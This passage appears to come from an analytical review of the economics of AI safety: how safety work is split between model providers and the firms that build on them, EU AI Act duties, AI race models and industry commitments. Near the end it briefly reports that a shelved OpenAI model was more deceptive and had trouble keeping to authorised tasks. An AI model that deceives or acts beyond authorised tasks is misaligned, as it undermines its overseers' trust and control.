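Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result. In their model a provider and a firm agree in advance how to divide the revenue from a product, and a safer product earns more. The provider first builds in some safety, s₀, and the firm then raises it to a final level, *s*. Each side's cost rises with the square of what it adds:

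provider's profit = δrs − c₀s₀²

firm's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − s₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the two sides' costs. For example, if *r* is 4, c₀ and c₁ are both 1, and the two sides share revenue equally, each side earns 2 from every unit of safety. Each then maximizes its profit by adding one unit, so total safety is 2 and each side makes a profit of 3.

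Suppose the government requires the firm to sell a product with safety of at least 1.8 but imposes no requirement on the provider. Before the rule, a provider that did no safety work would have earned only 2, because the firm would still have added just one unit. With the rule, the firm has to reach 1.8 by itself, so the provider can stop investing and earn 3.6. Safety therefore falls from 2 to 1.8. The firm's profit drops to 0.36, which is still better than having no product.

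| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Firm adds | Total safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Firm's product: 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Firm's product: 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Provider's model: 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Provider's model: 1.2, firm's product: 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, the rule backfires if the standard is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the provider earns more by continuing to invest. A standard above 2 can't lower safety, because it requires more than the provider and the firm would have delivered without it. A strict standard for the firm alone makes the product safer, but it leaves the firm with no profit, and the provider adds only enough to keep the firm from quitting.

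Standards of 1.2 for the provider and 2.4 for the firm raise safety and leave both better off than no rule. The two companies couldn't reach this outcome through promises alone. Once the provider had built in 1.2, the firm would make a profit of 3.4 by adding 1, compared with 3.36 by adding the 1.2 it had promised. The provider would then make 2.96, less than the 3 it makes with no deal, so it wouldn't agree. The law makes the promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

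Laufer and colleagues prove that, given costs of this form, some weak standard for the firm will backfire whenever the provider and the firm share the revenue. In another of their examples, one provider serves three firms in different fields. A standard for the firms alone lowered safety in two of the fields, and adding a standard for the provider prevented this.

But the effect can be very small. The fixed equal split exaggerates it, since a firm facing such a rule would presumably demand a larger share or more help. In one of the paper's examples, where the two sides choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the rule lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

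### Firms that add nothing

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, helps explain why some firms leave all the work to the provider. It models investment in a product's performance, without regulation. It divides firms into contributors, which improve the provider's model before selling it, free-riders, which sell it as it is, and abstainers, which don't use it. A firm is a free-rider if it can sell the unimproved model at a profit but a first small improvement would cost more than the firm's share of the extra revenue.

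If the same reasoning holds for safety, a free-rider's product is only as safe as the provider made it. Many small firms may be free-riders, since a firm that sells a few thousand dollars' worth of a product has little reason to pay for safety testing. The provider's spending doesn't replace any of theirs, so even modest improvements to the base model make their products safer. Tsoy's example doesn't show this because all of its firms are alike and share one target.

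The 2023 study also found that a provider can sometimes earn more by taking a smaller share of the revenue. If a firm can improve the product at half the provider's cost, a provider free to set the terms would keep two-thirds of the revenue and leave the firm the rest, because the firm's extra work makes the total larger. A dominant provider might therefore leave its customers enough revenue to pay for some safety work of their own.

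### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety. Suppose the law requires each of the 100 firms in the earlier example to reach 150. The provider still collects 625 examples, and each firm adds 125 instead of 75.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simplified costs and not modelling competition and fee negotiations directly. The timing of payment seems especially important. In the backfiring example, the two sides fix their shares before the provider invests. Once the standard binds, the provider's work can no longer raise revenue. It only saves the firm money, and the provider gets none of that saving. In Tsoy's paper, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge more for a model that makes compliance cheaper.

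Which account is more realistic depends on the contracts. Tsoy's is closer to cases where a provider trains a model and then negotiates prices, while the other is closer to long-term revenue-sharing deals. Many small customers pay the listed price without negotiating. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its predictions on real companies.

In Tsoy's model, a law requiring the provider to collect 2,500 examples instead of 625 would not make products safer, because each firm would cut its own from 75 to 50. In this example, a rule for the provider raises safety only if it requires more than 10,000 examples. A very strict rule could also make the provider leave the market.

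If the provider is made legally responsible for part of the firms' existing accident costs, it raises its fees to cover them, and both sides invest as much in safety as before. Additional penalties can raise that investment, but they also make AI less profitable for everyone. A subsidy for the provider's safety work avoids that drawback and could correct its underinvestment, but the government has to fund it, perhaps by taxing the firms that benefit.

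### What European law asks of each side

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the providers of base models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", and the firms that build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, tell downstream firms what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

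These duties mostly concern information, so they don't set a minimum level of safety like the one in the two economic models. Providers have further duties if their models pose what the law calls systemic risk, which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must test their models against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the models from theft. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk.

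A firm that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, this happens only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't know or estimate the original's training compute, it can use a fixed threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the thresholds as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

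Typical fine-tuning falls far below a third, and the Commission expects most of it to be exempt. The longest hostile retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. Reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as many. A firm can therefore weaken a model's refusals, by accident or on purpose, without coming near the threshold.

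Explaining the high threshold, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". But computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. The Commission could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, even if it took little computing power. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Even a firm that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

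Firms below the threshold may still have duties because of what their product does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. The EU has postponed the rules for these uses. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

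For now, many of the duties on providers apply before those on downstream firms, the reverse of the situation in which Laufer and colleagues expect a rule to backfire. The risk of backfiring could increase when the high-risk rules take effect. A firm that sells hiring software built on a smaller hosted model will have to meet those rules, while the model's provider will have to give the firm little more than information. If the provider counts on the firm to do the safety work, it may do less itself. If the model poses systemic risk, both the provider and the firm will have safety duties, which is closer to the combination that worked best in the example.

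### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2, 2027.

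The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel through which downstream firms can report a provider. In Tsoy's model, each firm deals with the provider alone. The channel could help with this problem, since one firm's complaint can lead to a correction that benefits all of them.

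Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but the EU is some way from achieving it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Concentration makes the unit's job more manageable because it has only a few dozen language-model developers to watch, whereas it could not examine every firm that fine-tunes a model. Enforcing the high-risk rules will depend largely on national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

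## Whether fewer competing developers take more care

The models by Tsoy and by Laufer and colleagues describe a provider and its customers, but a provider's rivals may affect how careful it is. A developer that fears losing its lead might skip safety tests to release a model sooner. If so, a market with few developers could be safer for a reason unrelated to shared controls. Most economic models of such races predict that danger increases with the number of rivals, but they differ on whether rivals can hold back voluntarily. There is hardly any direct evidence from real companies.

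### Arguments in both directions

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost per customer falls as customers are added. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition only among less capable models.

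Some have argued that concentration could help safety, because competitive pressure might lead developers to release products sooner and do less safety research. A developer with few rivals can give more weight to the accidents and misuse its models might cause. A small number of developers is also easier to monitor, especially for a regulator as small as the EU's evaluation unit.

Concentration could also make developers less careful. Customers with nowhere else to go put less pressure on a provider to improve its product, including its safety. A dominant developer also has larger profits, which it can spend on making models more capable as easily as on making them safer. Vipra and Korinek also warned of regulatory capture, in which firms gain so much influence over their regulator that its rules serve them instead of the public. For example, a dominant developer might lobby for requirements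 that new competitors can't afford to meet.

Their remedy has two parts. Competition authorities should keep the market contestable, so that a new firm could realistically enter, by stopping the leaders from selling below cost to drive out newcomers or taking over the markets for products built on their models. Regulators should also treat the leading developers rather like utilities, with standards for safety, reliability, privacy, pricing and equal access.

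These two parts partly work against each other. The easier it is for a newcomer to overtake the leader, the more reason the leader has to hurry. The safety standards would have to be strict enough to counteract that pressure, and regulators would have to resist capture while enforcing them.

### Races in which developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

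Skill varies at random between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

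(ε / *µ*) × *s* × *e* = ε / *n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the team chooses full safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
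| 1 | Only its own skill | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Only its own skill | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | Everyone's skill | 10% | 22% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

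Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects the technology's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

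The model also bears on the worry about concentrated profits. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because they can spend more on safety as well as speed.

Bueno de Mesquita suggested that firms may ask for regulation because a rule for everyone lets them be careful without falling behind. This motive would be hard to tell apart from an attempt at regulatory capture, so a company's support for regulation is weak evidence of either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that after the heads of several American AI companies supported slower development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms.

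### How shared risk speeds up a race

Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster labs would advance AI if they competed than if they followed a common rule, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits.

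Going more slowly can lower the risk because safety research has more time to catch up. But each lab gains from arriving first and bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it:

required reduction = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how strongly a lab prefers earlier earnings. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, Gan uses *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, so the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

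A common rule that sets one speed for all the labs requires a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25%. The rule accounts for the whole hazard and gives no lab an advantage. Setting *N* to 1 in the formula gives the same result, so a single lab would go as slowly as labs under the common rule.

| Market | Required reduction in hazard per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
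|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow the labs if the assumptions were right, but it can't show that three labs would take 18 months. If racing labs are instead assumed to face a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

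The table also assumes that, at a given speed, the total hazard is the same however many labs there are. In another version, each additional lab adds its own hazard. The labs may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

In this model, each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety work, so labs can take more care only by going more slowly. Gan also treats catastrophe as loss of control over AI, which leaves out most of the misuse that refusal training is meant to prevent.

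If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead and the race would disappear. Each lab's research would affect the timing and risk equally for everyone, so its interests would match the group's. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule, however many labs there were.

Gan calls this open source, but it is different from releasing a model's weights. A developer that publishes weights months after training still has a lead during those months, and it may never explain how it made the model. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also benefit from published discoveries.

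### When two rivals can hold back

The labs in Gan's model choose their research share once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm wants to keep advancing as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing a disaster. For example, it would accept a 2% chance of disaster for 3% higher profits. They prove that two firms always go at least as far as one firm would alone, because a rival's progress can make further progress more valuable.

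Competing firms don't necessarily go further than a single firm would. One proof shows that two firms stop exactly where one would if a rival's progress has no effect on the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, and each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, however, both may race until disaster is certain.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the two firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Let α be how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the effective hazard of racing, λ:

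- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't keep to a permanent agreement to go at the speed of safety.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or they may both keep to the speed of safety. Each pattern is stable once it starts.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, both can keep to the speed of safety, and racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer stable.

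With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two dividing lines are 0.5 and 1.

This suggests that merging the two firms would help mainly in the middle range of risk, where both would prefer to go slowly but competition may keep them racing. In the low-risk range, both firms earn more by racing than by going slowly enough to be safe, so a single owner would also prefer to go fast. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that seems low to them could still be unacceptable to everyone else.

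Restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and each firm's progress stays hidden from its rival for six months. A firm that breaks the agreement can then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range, a long enough delay can make restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report progress sooner.

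### Where the models disagree

| Model | Number of developers | What they choose | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Level of safety, once | Usually more danger, with one exception |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Division of resources between speed and safety | More danger |
| Gan | One to five in the calculations | Speed, once, with safety work fixed | More danger |
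| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two, compared with one | When to stop | Two go at least as far as one |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Always two | Speed, at every moment | Not examined |

The clearest disagreement is over whether information makes developers more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results probably differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms in the second model keep watching each other, so they can also use it to check that a rival is holding back, and to respond if it isn't.

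*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason why information can help, since competitors who discover that they are far apart may compete less hard. But those who discover that they are close may cut safety to get ahead. *Racing to Ruin* adds that a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first. At some levels of trust, speeding up detection therefore makes early stopping harder at first, and easier only as detection gets faster still.

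These models concern disasters that hurt every firm, whereas Tsoy's model concerns everyday errors. Having fewer developers could therefore lead them to take more care over catastrophic risks without making their ordinary products more reliable.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four things:

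- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

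The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still make the race less dangerous if the audits lead to more safety work. When Gan raised every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the labs hadn't also raised capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same amount of safety work and a shared rule on speed, the chance was 4%.

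One lab's promise to slow down also achieved much less than a common rule. When one of the three labs adopted the slow pace, the other two reduced their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 57%. Gan doesn't model how well auditors or board committees work, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the accord's oversight.

The accord somewhat supports the idea that a concentrated market is easier to govern, because six signatures covered most of the leading American developers. But no Chinese developer signed it, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this could raise antitrust concerns, since rivals that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

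### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to act as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

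A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

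Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and a much larger share of its participants were South African. The difference was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was weaker in the type of regression they had preregistered. In that regression, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the player's own last choice had been Safe.

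The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead.

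Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether more players would have made people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the economic models are about disasters that hurt everyone. The result on copying still suggests that one careless competitor can make another careless, even in a market with only two.

### What real developers do

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* said studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han still described direct evidence on competition and unsafe development as limited. A good test would compare how much developers spend on safety before and after a rival enters or leaves the market.

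Some developers say that rivals keep them from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are consistent with the race models, but a company that doesn't want to slow down also has a reason to blame its rivals.

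OpenAI has shown that a developer can delay a model despite strong competition. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

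OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without a new flagship for only a few weeks longer than planned. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked that model second overall, behind one from Anthropic. OpenAI therefore seems to have stayed among the leaders despite the delay, but it might have been less willing to accept a delay of a year.

The decision can be used to support either side of the argument about concentration. OpenAI held the model back despite strong rivals, which counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution. But it was also one of a few leading companies, and a smaller developer in a crowded market might not have been able to wait. A company that shelves a release may also keep making its models more capable internally, and that is the part of the race that Gan's common rule would slow.
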